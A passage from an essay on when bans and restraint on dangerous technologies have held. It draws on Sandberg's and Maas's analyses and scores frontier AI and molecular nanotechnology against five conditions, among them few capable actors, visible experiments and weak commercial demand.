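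The conjecture therefore depends on whether the risk falls quickly enough. It fell for reproductive cloning, which most countries banned after the birth of Dolly the sheep and which, Sandberg observes, hardly anyone wanted anyway. But the risk rises for many technologies, because tools get cheaper and more people learn to use them. Sandberg expects somebody to develop cheap, easily concealed deadly technologies eventually, regardless of the law. He sees this as a reason to coordinate against the most dangerous ones and to develop protective technologies first, as Bostrom recommended.

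Even if the conjecture is true, fifty years of restraint on a dangerous technology would protect two generations.

### Conditions under which restraint has held

Sandberg compared successful bans with failed ones and found that none was completely effective. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and failed, because anyone could copy the code. Bans on recreational drugs have not stopped people from making and using them. American efforts against online gambling worked better because Congress stopped banks and card companies from handling the payments, which gave the state a few large firms to supervise. He concluded that bans work best when the necessary equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, and when one authority makes and enforces the decision.

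His findings and the cases above suggest five conditions that help:

- **Few capable actors.** Only utilities and governments can build a reactor, and only a few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell.
- **Visible experiments.** A building site or a balloon launch gives opponents something to object to. He Jiankui kept his work secret and finished it.
- **A public disaster.** Chernobyl and Fukushima decided the Italian votes. The reaction need not match the harm, since the Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. Opposition to geoengineering and mirror life arose without any disaster.
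- **Weak commercial demand.** Few people wanted to clone themselves, and nobody could send the world a bill for cooling it.
- **A substitute.** Germany could burn coal and gas, couples could test their embryos, and drug companies could run ordinary vaccine trials.

Nearly every technology that was held back had a substitute, although some substitutes were worse or more expensive. People may find it much easier to give up one way of getting something they want than to give up the thing itself.

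The table scores frontier AI and MNT on each condition. "Yes" means that the condition holds and so favours restraint.

| Condition | Frontier AI | MNT |
|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Partly. A few companies train the strongest models, but others catch up within months or a year or two. | Yes for the first assembler, which would need a large programme. No once nanofactories can copy themselves. |
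| Visible experiments | Partly. Large data centres are easy to see, but outsiders cannot tell what they are computing. | Partly. A large programme might attract attention, but its laboratories would resemble ordinary chemistry. |
| A public disaster | Not yet. The incidents of 2026 led companies to pause some work, but no government ordered them to stop. | No. Nothing exists that could go wrong, and the first serious accident might be too large to learn from. |
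| Weak commercial demand | No. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, and investors expect large profits. | Yes today, because there is no product to sell. No if a nanofactory worked. |
| A substitute | Partly. Narrower AI systems could do some of the work, with less risk. | Partly. Drexler thinks that AI applied to robotics and research could have broadly similar effects. |

Maas adds some features that made it easier for one country or institution to stop by itself, including a long development path with no profitable intermediate products, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. He judged in 2022 that these were absent or weaker in AI. AI companies have earned money from each generation of their models, which pays for the next, whereas MNT's long development path has not produced profits.

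The scores can change. A serious public disaster could turn opinion against AI as quickly as Chernobyl turned Italian voters against nuclear power, possibly before anyone had worked out which rules would help. AI Impacts observed that many people took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish reactors, although it was at least as good a reason to design them better. The scores for MNT would move the other way if somebody built a working nanofactory, because commercial demand and the number of capable actors would both rise.
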